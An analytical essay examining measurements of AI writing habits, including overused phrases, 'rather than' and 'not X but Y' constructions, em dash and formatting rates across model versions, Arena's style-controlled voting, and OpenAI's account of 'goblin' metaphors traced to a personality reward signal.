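A lower divergence doesn't mean that readers will notice fewer tics, because a repeated odd phrase is easier to notice than a small shortage of "the". Franzen adds that the measure only describes how close a model's total word use is to that of the human web articles Graphite selected. It doesn't show whether a reader would think a person wrote a particular article.

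### How much the method affects the count

The cut-off at twice the human rate is arbitrary. Graphite's count drops by one when a model's use of a phrase falls from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate, a difference no reader would notice, but stays the same when it falls from 100 to 3 times. A new version could therefore use many of the most overused phrases far less often without losing many tells. Counting again at thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 would reveal this, and the downloadable data should make that easy.

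Graphite's interactive chart for the update includes words and phrases that appear in at least 250 articles in at least one of the collections, and chance matters most for those near this threshold. Suppose a word appears 250 times in a model's articles and 125 times in an equal amount of human text. The ratio is 2, but if the occurrences are independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.5. Some of the apparent turnover between versions must therefore come from items whose true rate barely changed.

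There are also more tells than habits. Graphite lists "this matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" separately among its examples for Opus 5.5, although all three could come from one habit of telling readers that something is important. A developer who removed that habit would remove several tells.

Inc. Russia lists three-word patterns that Opus 5.5 used and that appeared in none of the human articles, including "this matters because" and "this guide walks". Graphite leaves such items out of its interactive chart because dividing by a human rate of zero gives no finite ratio. They may well be among the strongest signs of AI writing, but their absence from 10,000 human articles doesn't mean that people never write them. The true share could still be as high as about 3 articles in 10,000. Even then, a pattern in 250 of a model's 10,000 articles would be at least 80 times as common as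 in human ones.

The phrase "This guide walks" may also reflect the kind of article as well as the model's style. A model given a summary and asked for an article may write a how-to guide where the human author told a story. Massaro (2026) found that longer word sequences in model text correlate with its meaning and concluded that style and content can't be cleanly separated. This overlap affects single words less than three-word phrases.

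All the models received the same prompt, which, Franzen reports, didn't ask them to imitate a human author or avoid known signs of AI writing. This is a sensible way to compare defaults, but it is little guide to what people publish after giving their own instructions. The research organisation Epoch AI tested AI detectors on AI text and on 495 human passages from 99 authors. The detectors almost always caught AI text written from a basic prompt, but they missed a substantial share of the AI text written to imitate an author's style, especially in scientific writing.

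A vague instruction may do much less. Opace's *AI detector testing, in the open* reports that telling a model to write like a human lowered detection of full-length documents only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. Opace is a commercial agency that publishes its own detector tests, so this result needs independent confirmation. Opace also tested 98 famous "AI phrases" against a twofold threshold in two separate collections. Only 21 passed in both, and 13 were more typical of people. Checking a second collection takes little effort and would make Graphite's tells more convincing.

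### Mannered prose and the developers' own advice

Graphite also scored "mannered prose", the use of metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. This habit doesn't depend on particular words. The term is Anthropic's, and Graphite links it to the company's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5.1.

Claude Opus 5 scored articles on 1,000 of the topics, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude's score rose by 19 per cent between Opus 4 and Opus 5, while the number of tells fell by more than a quarter. Someone who followed only the tells would have concluded that Claude's style was steadily becoming plainer. The score then fell by 37 per cent in Opus 5.5, to about 1.6 times the human average.

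The judge, Opus 5, was scoring articles by Claude models, including its own. Clubic reports that it scored them blind, but it might still have favoured prose like its own. The results give little sign of that, since Opus 5 gave its own articles 16.75, far worse than the 7.91 it gave GPT-6 Astra. The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is harder to trust, because if Anthropic had trained Opus 5.5 to satisfy a similar judge with the same definition, the score would fall even if human readers noticed little improvement. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so. Scores from people, or from another company's model, would help to settle the matter.

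Still, a developer that names a habit in its own guide evidently knows about it. Druck suspects that developers test for well-known habits and try to remove them, though his study can't show which training decisions caused a change. Punto Informatico notes that OpenAI, too, promised clearer writing from GPT-6 Sol and Luna, with less jargon and fewer odd phrases. Druck doubts that developers control such habits as closely as people assume, because they can run only a limited number of tests and always miss something.

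### The rise of "rather than"

One habit that seems to have been missed is corrective framing, which means explaining what something is by saying what it isn't. Druck's measure includes phrases such as "rather than", "not just" and "not simply", and GPT-6 Astra used such phrases about 12 times as often as the human writers.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, examined "rather than" in research on natural language processing. They gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked for full papers. None of the prompts contained the phrase. These are the rates per 1,000 words in the originals and the models' first drafts:

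| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o used "rather than" about as often as people did, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol used it in every paper. Its rate rose by 22 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, but the related pattern "X, not Y" became more than five times as common, so someone who tracked only "rather than" would have missed most of the change. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which wrote papers from a smaller set of the 2019 abstracts, used "rather than" between 0.72 and 0.89 times per 1,000 words, well above the human rate but about half that of the newer GPT models.

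The same study shows how quickly a human baseline can go out of date. GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" 18 times as often as it appeared in the 2019 originals. When the researchers repeated the test with 200 papers from 2026, the model's rate was 2.24 and the human rate was 1.06, a ratio of only 2.1. The model's writing had hardly changed, but the human-authored papers had, probably because many people wrote theirs with a model's help. "Rather than" would barely count as a tell under Graphite's rule if the newer papers were the baseline. This strongly supports Graphite's decision to use articles from before ChatGPT.

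Not every use bothers readers. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses without knowing where they came from. One found 11.5 per cent of those from 2026 papers annoying and the other 8.3 per cent, and they found almost none from 2019 annoying. Across the whole sample, one marked 91 uses as annoying and the other 66, but they agreed on only 19. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a similar construction in Mandarin, also separates how often an expression appears from whether it suits its context.

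### Trouble with "not X but Y"

Software finds "rather than" easily, but looser patterns are much harder to find. *Antislop* (2025), which describes a method for removing repetitive patterns from model output, catches "not X, but Y" using long search expressions with dozens of exceptions for words that would otherwise produce false matches.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compares how often three Claude models and people use the construction in each of seven genres. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times, a ratio of 2.2. In informal questions and answers, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words and people 8.2 times, a ratio of about 0.2. If these figures are right, the models overuse the construction in some genres and underuse it in others, which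 a single average would hide.

The evidence is thin, though. The comparison of speeches uses 17 passages by models and 19 by people, including Lincoln and Jefferson. The two p-values are 0.03 and 0.05, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would be significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once.

The detector may be a bigger problem. Boggia tested an Italian version against human annotations and found that 82 per cent of its matches were real examples in model text, but only 17 per cent were in human text. Nobody has published the same test for the English version. If the English version had the same error rates, and missed similar shares of real examples in both kinds of text, the corrected rates for speeches would be 27.5 for models and 2.5 for people, which would raise the ratio from 2.2 to about 11. For questions and answers, the ratio would rise from about 0.2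 to about 0.8, and most of the models' apparent underuse would disappear.

### Did post-training create these habits?

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared base models with the assistants made from them to see whether post-training adds to such habits. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models. The rates were compared with a baseline of about 30 million tokens from training datasets for language models, mainly The Pile. On average, 19.9 of the 24 features differed from the baseline by more than 10 per cent.

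Four of the base models had a matching assistant in the sample. No assistant differed significantly from its base model, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't make the divergence worse, but the data don't support such a firm conclusion. The average ratio to the baseline rose in three pairs, by factors of about 2.4, 2.7 and 13, and fell by 14 per cent in the fourth. Only two of the assistants, both Llama models from Meta, were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as supervised fine-tuning. Their averages moved in opposite directions, and a comparison with the base model can't separate the effects of the two steps.

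The averages are also very unstable because a single feature can dominate them. OLMo-1B-Instruct used its 24 features at an average of 105 times the baseline, but more than four-fifths of that average came from headings alone. This instability means a large effect can easily fail to reach significance.

Mahapatra thinks the ratios are high because chat prompts mostly call for formal explanations, while The Pile contains all sorts of documents. That is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer a parallel corpus, in which the texts being compared cover the same subjects. According to Boggia's summary, the parallel-corpus research found that assistants differ more from human writers than base models do.

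Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in preference data, the choices between answers that are used to train models. Raters in open datasets tended to choose answers that contained "rather than". Open reward models, which score answers during training, gave higher scores to sentences with a "rather than" clause than to the same sentences without it. System prompts could also encourage the phrase. In one dataset where these prompts were assigned at random, models told to be honest used it more often than models told to be helpful.

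But the researchers found no such rise in Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of post-training. In papers it wrote from the 2019 abstracts, "rather than" appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.09 times after training on preferences and 0.04 times in the final model. In papers from the 2026 abstracts, the rate fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and then 0.21. Tülu is a small model and wrote much shorter papers than requested, so it may be a poor guide to commercial models. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from the commercial developers' preference data and training objectives.

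## Em dashes, headings and answer length

The em dash, the long dash that joins two clauses or sets off an aside, should be one of the easiest traits to track because software can search for a single character. By late 2025 people treated it as a cliché of ChatGPT (TBPN Digest, *Has AI ruined the em dash?*, 2025). The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since almost stopped using it, though two counts of how often one of these models uses it differ by a factor of 50.

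### Ten essays by twelve models

In *The Last Fingerprint*, independent researcher Freeburg (2026) asked each of twelve models from five developers to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, with no system prompt and the default sampling settings. In the free condition, the prompt contained only the request. In the prose-only condition, it also asked for flowing paragraphs without headings, bullet points, bold text or lists, but didn't mention dashes. Each model wrote about 10,000 words per condition, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote only three essays in each because of API request limits.

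These are the rates per 1,000 words. The last column combines headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists.

| Model | Em dashes, free | Em dashes, prose-only | Formatting, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
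| GPT-4o mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The prose-only instruction removed all formatting from the output of every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, which kept 0.9 formatting features per 1,000 words. Its effect on em dashes varied much more, from a reduction of only 14 per cent in GPT-4.1 to one of 98 per cent in Claude Opus 4.6. The two Llama models wrote no em dashes in about 40,000 words, and Freeburg checked that they hadn't used shorter dashes or double hyphens instead.

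For a human baseline, Freeburg counted dashes in eight published essays totaling 57,232 words. The average was 3.23 per 1,000 words, but single essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate was more than three times that average but lower than the highest essay's. Ordinary web pages contain far fewer em dashes than these essays. Pew Research Center, which sampled 490,000 English-language pages, found about 0.58 per 1,000 words at the start of 2023.

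Among OpenAI's models, the em dash rate rose from 4.12 in GPT-4o to 10.62 in GPT-4.1, then fell to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. These changes are too large to be chance, but the low rates are imprecise. GPT-5.4's rate is based on about 14 dashes in ten essays, and when Freeburg repeated the free condition for a second experiment, it was 0.75, about half as high.

### A lower default or better obedience

The second experiment added an explicit ban, "Do not use em dashes", to the instruction against formatting. Freeburg tested four models:

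| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Formatting banned | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Formatting and dashes banned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

How often a model uses em dashes by default is separate from how well it follows an instruction to avoid them. Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 both used many by default, but when told not to use any, Opus 4.6 used none and GPT-4.1 still used a third as many. In 5,000-word essays, the instruction cut GPT-4.1's rate by only half, from 14.03 to 6.97 per 1,000 words.

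The share of answers without any dashes is a better measure of compliance than the rate, because someone who bans dashes wants none. At GPT-4.1's rate of 3.86 per 1,000 words, about 98 per cent of 1,000-word essays would still contain at least one dash if dashes occurred independently of each other.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed to custom instructions, the standing requests that a user can save in ChatGPT, as a way to stop it from using em dashes, according to TBPN Digest. His claim is about how well ChatGPT follows such an instruction, not how many dashes it writes for the many people who never use the setting. Testing it would require counting dashes in the versions before and after the change, each with and without the instruction. If the rate fell only with the instruction, ChatGPT got better at following it. If the rate also fell without the instruction,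 the default changed too.

Freeburg's experiment doesn't test Altman's claim, because it put the ban on em dashes in an API prompt rather than in the ChatGPT app's custom instructions. GPT-4.1 is also older than the claim. GPT-5.4 is newer and obeyed the ban, but it would have used few dashes anyway, only seven or eight in ten essays at a rate of 0.75 per 1,000 words. A harder test would ban dashes and then ask the model to continue a passage full of them.

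### Leaked formatting or raters' taste?

Freeburg traces the dashes to Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. A number sign makes a heading, asterisks make bold text and a hyphen starts a list item. Software documentation and many forums use Markdown, so training data contains a lot of it. Freeburg argues that models learn from this text to use dashes of all kinds as boundaries between units. When a prompt asks for plain prose, the headings and lists disappear, but the em dash remains because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

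A simpler explanation is that models' em dashes come from post-training alone. On this account, raters preferred prose that seemed polished, which had more dashes, and reinforcement learning pushed models towards it. Freeburg agrees that post-training determines how often models use the dash, but argues that raters' taste can't explain why models were already producing it, or why they still use it when told not to use formatting.

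Neither objection is convincing. Human essays contain plenty of em dashes, so a model could learn to use them from ordinary prose without Markdown. And a ban on headings and lists doesn't cover punctuation, so models keep using commas under it too. Freeburg asserts that semicolons don't persist under the ban to the same degree, but the experiment counted only em dashes and formatting, so it offers no evidence for this.

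If dashes were leaked formatting, models that format more should also use more dashes. Across the twelve models, formatting and dash rates in the free condition correlate at about 0.57. This gives the idea some support, but the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and models from the same developer aren't independent. There are also large exceptions, such as GPT-4o mini, which used six times as much formatting as Claude Opus 4.6 but fewer than half as many dashes.

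The Claude results pose another problem for the theory. A ban on formatting removed nearly all of Opus 4.6's dashes, which suggests that dashes and formatting are connected in that model, but Freeburg's central claim is that such a ban leaves dashes in place. The theory can explain both outcomes, because it attributes high dash rates to post-training that amplified the habit and low rates to post-training that suppressed it. Freeburg acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to refute.

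The most direct test compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, run on the same computer with the same compression of the weights:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Words | Em dashes | Formatting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8,186 | 4 | 28 |
| Tuned model | 9,241 | 0 | 5 |

Freeburg takes the four dashes as evidence of a latent tendency that Meta's post-training removed. But four is a small sample. Even if both models used dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's output about one time in 20. The base model's rate, 0.49 per 1,000 words, is also close to the lowest of the eight human essays and slightly below the rate on web pages, so it isn't high enough to need a special explanation. *The Last Fingerprint* contrasts Meta's result with OpenAI's, whose training supposedly "amplified" dashes to 14.03 per 1,000 words. But that figure comes from the 5,000-word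 essays, and OpenAI has not released the base model needed to measure a starting rate.

The explanation that raters like em dashes has somewhat better support. Freeburg cites a post in which Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had adjusted the frequency of em dashes in response to user preference. But there is no experiment in which people rate the same passages with and without dashes. Other explanations point to the training data, either nineteenth-century books or professional writing. According to TBPN Digest, em dashes are 4.4 times as common in professional writing as in average text. The training data could explain why a base model uses dashes at all, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4.1 uses so many and Llama uses none. Differences in post-training are the most likely reason for that gap, and the role of Markdown remains unproven.

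### Two counts of the same fall

The clearest drop in em dash use between successive versions is from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. The comparison platform Arena measured it in chat answers from August and September and posted the results on X on 26 September, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports. Graphite measured it in the articles it had collected for its study of tells, and Franzen gives the rates.

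| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Arena, chat answers | Graphite, articles | Arena ÷ Graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.2 | 2.92 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.015 | 53 |
| Fall | 95% | 99.5% | |

Both counts show that em dashes nearly vanished, and no plausible difference in method would explain two falls that large. But the counts differ widely on how rare em dashes became. Arena's count fell to a nineteenth of its old level and Graphite's to about a two-hundredth, although the two percentages look close. In Arena's data, the average Opus 5.5 answer would contain 0.4 dashes, so a regular user would still see one every few answers. In Graphite's data, a dash appears about once in 67,000 words, roughly the length of a short novel.

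If the only difference were that models used five times as many dashes in chat as in articles, Opus 5.5 would have a rate of about 0.08 in Arena's count, a tenth of the actual figure. Multiplying by 5 and adding a constant 0.73 dashes per 1,000 words reproduces both of Arena's rates. This proves nothing, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can always match two figures, but it suggests looking for a reason why models use more dashes in chat and for a source of dashes that stays constant across versions.

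The type of request could account for much of the multiplier. Graphite gave every model the same prompt for an article, while Arena's visitors ask for whatever they like. Many chat answers contain lists in which a dash separates a term from its explanation. Length also matters. In Freeburg's tests, Opus 4.6 used 8.46 dashes per 1,000 words in short essays and 12.91 in long ones. Arena also used only answers written with a high reasoning setting, which may affect style.

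The constant part could come from the users. If someone asks Opus 5.5 to correct only the spelling in a passage with ten em dashes, the corrected passage should still have all ten. It could also come from languages other than English. Graphite's articles are all in English, according to Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*, but people use chatbots in many languages. Russian, for instance, often has a dash where English has "is". As an invented example, if Arena counted every language and 3 per cent of the words were Russian, with 25 dashes per 1,000 words, the Russian text alone would add 0.75 dashes per 1,000 words to the overall rate.

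Rules for counting dashes also differ, which can change the results. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, by the programmer lalitm, reports that Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in comments, the notes that programmers leave in code. In one session, lalitm switched from Claude Fable to Opus 5 partway through and changed nothing else. Fable had written 11 em dashes in comments before the switch. A script that searches only for the em dash character would find hardly any dashes in Opus 5's comments, while one that also counts double hyphens would find them but would include the hyphens in computer commands such as "--help". xAI's Grok poses a similar problem. Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from* found that it mixes em dashes, spaced em dashes and the shorter en dashes.

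The method of averaging can also affect the measured rate of em dashes. Suppose a 50-word answer contains two dashes and a 950-word answer contains four. Pooling the answers gives a rate of 6 dashes per 1,000 words, but their separate rates are 40 and 4.2, which average 22. If short chat answers are dense with dashes, averaging the separate rates will give a much higher figure than pooling.

Running one script over both sets of answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in counting, and Graphite's articles are already available to download. Until someone does this, a rate from one collection shouldn't be the "before" figure for a rate from the other. Comparing Graphite's 2.92 for Opus 5 with Arena's 0.8 for Opus 5.5, for example, would give a fall of 73 per cent, much smaller than the fall either organisation found.

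OpenAI's models show a similar fall. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 95 per cent less often than GPT-5, and that Astra and Opus 5.5 both now use far fewer than people did before ChatGPT. But a lack of em dashes is weak evidence that AI wrote a text, because at the web-page rate of 0.58 per 1,000 words, more than half of 1,000-word texts would contain none.

### Shorter sentences, longer answers

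Semicolons and sentence length also changed between the two Claude versions. These are Arena's other figures, again from IT之家:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 | −73% |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 | −17% |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 | +6% |

Opus 5.5 uses fewer dashes and semicolons than Opus 5 and writes shorter sentences, and these are probably one change. Per 1,000 words, dashes and semicolons together fell by about 19, while the number of sentences rose by 17, to about 100. That is about what would happen if Opus 5.5 wrote a full stop in most of the places where Opus 5 wrote a dash or a semicolon. The match could be a coincidence, since a pair of dashes around an aside doesn't turn neatly into one full stop. But someone who counts fewer dashes, fewer semicolons and shorter sentences as three separate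 improvements might be counting the same change three times.

The drop in semicolons is also weak evidence against the Markdown theory, because Markdown doesn't use them. A general effort to simplify the prose would explain both declines. Anthropic described such an effort when it released Opus 5.5. According to the French site Menow, the company wants the model to get to the point sooner, use less heavy phrasing and follow users' style preferences more precisely. Arena's counts can measure only the model's default style, so they can't show whether it follows those preferences better.

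The blogger thezvi reported in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* that an unusually large number of people disliked talking to Opus 5, partly because of its repeated tics and "endless overly complex sentences". Long sentences could still be common in its paragraphs despite the average of 12 words per sentence if Arena's software counts headings and list items as sentences, since these would lower the average.

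Ten of Arena's twelve writing measures improved by Arena's standards. The exceptions were presumably length and hedging. Menow reports that words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more frequent, but gives no figure. More hedging isn't necessarily worse, because answers should show uncertainty where it exists, and a word count can't distinguish justified hedges from habitual ones.

The rise in length is the least certain of these results. Arena posted its analysis four days after the release, so the Opus 5.5 answers probably come from only a few days, while the Opus 5 answers could come from several weeks. A slightly different mix of questions could easily explain a 6 per cent rise in average length, but not a 95 per cent drop in dashes.

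### Headings, bullets and the votes they win

Freeburg's essays contain the best available counts of formatting by version. OpenAI's GPT-4o used 5.38 formatting features per 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 6.27 and GPT-5.4 used none. Anthropic's models also seem to have come to use less formatting, from 5.36 features in Claude Haiku 3.5 and 6.15 in Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.96 in Claude Opus 4.6. But Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are models of different sizes, so that drop may partly reflect size.

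These counts come from essays, where headings and bullets are least expected. A model that leaves them out of essays may still fill an answer about train times with bold text. The total also combines four kinds of formatting, so it can't show whether headings fell while bold text rose. It also varies with the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B had 1.91 features per 1,000 words in the main experiment, but only 0.54 when Freeburg ran a compressed copy locally. Freeburg didn't count emoji, so these figures can't show whether newer versions use fewer.

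Visitors' votes on Arena, called Chatbot Arena in 2024, provide better evidence on why models format so much. *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, the researchers who ran the site, measured how much length and formatting affected those votes.

Arena's rankings rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b:

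Probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50 per cent. Style control adds a term to the difference for each of four features, namely length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold elements:

Probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by their sum and then rescaled so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. Each γ shows how strongly a feature attracts votes. The researchers estimated the strengths and the γ values together from the votes:

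| γ for each feature | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four features included | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Only formatting included | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Only length included | 0.267 | | | |

Length affected votes far more than anything else. Between two equally strong models, an answer one rescaled unit longer would win about 56 per cent of the votes, while an answer with one more unit of lists would win less than 51 per cent. Lists appeared to have more than three times as large an effect when the analysis left out length. Most of that apparent effect arose because answers with lists tend to be longer.

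When the researchers controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th in the rankings and Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A small model could evidently gain several places by writing long, well-formatted answers.

The analysis can't prove that voters like length for its own sake. As LMSYS point out, an answer that works through a problem step by step is often both longer and better, so the analysis would count some of that quality as an effect of length. A randomised trial comparing short and long versions of the same content would separate the two effects. The pattern also appeared outside Arena. The later *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, on a leaderboard run by Scale AI, found strong preferences for longer and more formatted answers among people who compared models during ordinary chats.

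A developer that trained on such votes without correction would reward length, and each round of training could make answers a little longer. Removing formatting would lose few votes by comparison. That may be one reason formatting could disappear from GPT-5.4's essays while Claude's answers kept getting longer, though neither company has published the reward signals that would confirm it.

### Em dashes in medical preprints

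The effect on published writing appears after a delay. A preregistered study of 69,632 medRxiv preprints from 2020 to 2025 found that the share of Discussion sections with at least one em dash rose from 4.23 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 11.58 per cent afterwards, an increase of 7.35 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.94 to 7.77).

The rise came late, with the share still near 4 per cent through 2023 before it reached 8.0 per cent in 2024 and 20.3 per cent in 2025. Pew's web pages show no early jump either, with 5.79 em dashes per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 and 5.32 a year later. "Delve" had already peaked in preprints by the time em dash use rose sharply. Newer versions may explain part of the delay, since GPT-4.1 used more than twice as many dashes as GPT-4o in Freeburg's essays, but the spread of chatbots among authors and the time it takes to write a paper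 would also contribute.

Two checks make it unlikely that the increase was due to chance. When the researchers split the years before ChatGPT at an artificial date, the share changed by only 0.13 points, a difference chance could explain. There was also essentially no rise in boilerplate sections, where authors have little reason to ask a model for help. The design can't prove that models caused the increase, and people may have changed their own habits, using em dashes either more or less. Keleher, for example, describes switching from em dashes to spaced en dashes to avoid looking like a chatbot.

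If human authors' use of em dashes had stayed at 4.2 per cent, the lower bound that Holzwarth and colleagues used for marker words would also apply here. Models would then have helped with at least (20.3 − 4.2) ÷ (100 − 4.2), or about 17 per cent, of the Discussion sections in 2025. The true share could be several times higher, because many assisted sections contain no dash. The measure should become even less sensitive from 2026. As authors move to models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the share of papers with em dashes could fall back towards 4 per cent while the share written with a model's help continues to rise.

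## Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5: a word habit traced to a reward signal

Developers seldom disclose the reward signals that shape a model's style, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces a word habit to one such signal. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* quotes a user who said the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins.

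OpenAI's account is unusually informative about causes because its staff could study the answers a model wrote during training, the scores those answers received and the examples used for fine-tuning. But OpenAI didn't release any of this material.

### A word check after complaints about GPT-5.1

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for the check to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

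OpenAI notes that bugs in a model usually show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training metric, but this one did not. The check found the two words because one person had happened to notice them. The numbers still didn't seem alarming, so OpenAI left the matter alone for several months.

The habit may be older than GPT-5.1, in which case training amplified something the models already did. OpenAI links to a Reddit thread about how ChatGPT refers to people, and users were already noticing goblins in April 2025, when GPT-4o was still in use. These early reports also count against a theory on forums that the models had picked up the word from people who called GPT-5 a "research goblin", since GPT-5 didn't exist yet.

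### Two-thirds of the goblins from one personality

Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and both OpenAI and its users noticed. This time the company broke down its traffic by personality, a ChatGPT setting that changes the system prompt. The prompt for one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

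Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses shows how far each group was from the ChatGPT average:

Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7 times the average

All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34 times the average

Nerdy ÷ all others: 26.7 ÷ 0.34 = about 78

"Goblin" therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. A tester who never chose Nerdy would have seen the word at about a third of the average rate. These figures count mentions, not answers that contain the word, so a few Nerdy answers that repeated it many times could account for part of the gap.

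OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument reasonable but not enough, because internet culture could still have supplied the vocabulary. The clustering could also have simpler explanations. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, and people who want a nerdy mentor may ask more questions about fantasy games.

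A comparison with an earlier version helps to rule these out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, explains that there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so the main baseline is GPT-5.2 Thinking. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the changes in "goblin" mentions from OpenAI's chart, and *OpenAI’s Goblins*, a Substack article, adds the figure for Professional:

| Personality | Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 ÷ GPT-5.2 |
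|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Professional | −7% | 0.9 |
| Efficient | fell | below 1 |

Mentions of goblins grew 39.8-fold under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If they grew about 1.64-fold elsewhere, as they did under Default, and if the 78-fold ratio describes GPT-5.4, then Nerdy answers from GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other answers did (78 × 1.64 ÷ 39.8). Fantasy fans presumably liked the Nerdy setting just as much in the earlier version, so they can't explain the rise from 3 to 78. The prompt can't explain it either, unless OpenAI rewrote it between the two versions. Training is therefore the likely cause.

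### Did the reward signal favour goblins?

OpenAI suspected that the habit came from the part of training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers a model had written during reinforcement learning. One group contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and the other answered the same tasks without either word. The researchers could see how each reward signal had scored the two groups. Because the tasks were the same, a dataset full of fantasy stories couldn't by itself create a difference in scores.

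The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, it scored answers with a creature word higher than answers without one. If creature words had no connection with the score, the figure should have been about 50 per cent.

The strength of this result depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. The smallest number that can produce 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about once in 75 tries, and checking several reward signals makes it more likely that at least one would look that lopsided by chance. With a few hundred datasets, chance could be practically ruled out. Even with only 21, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the signal that stood out by luck also belonged to the personality where the goblins were concentrated.

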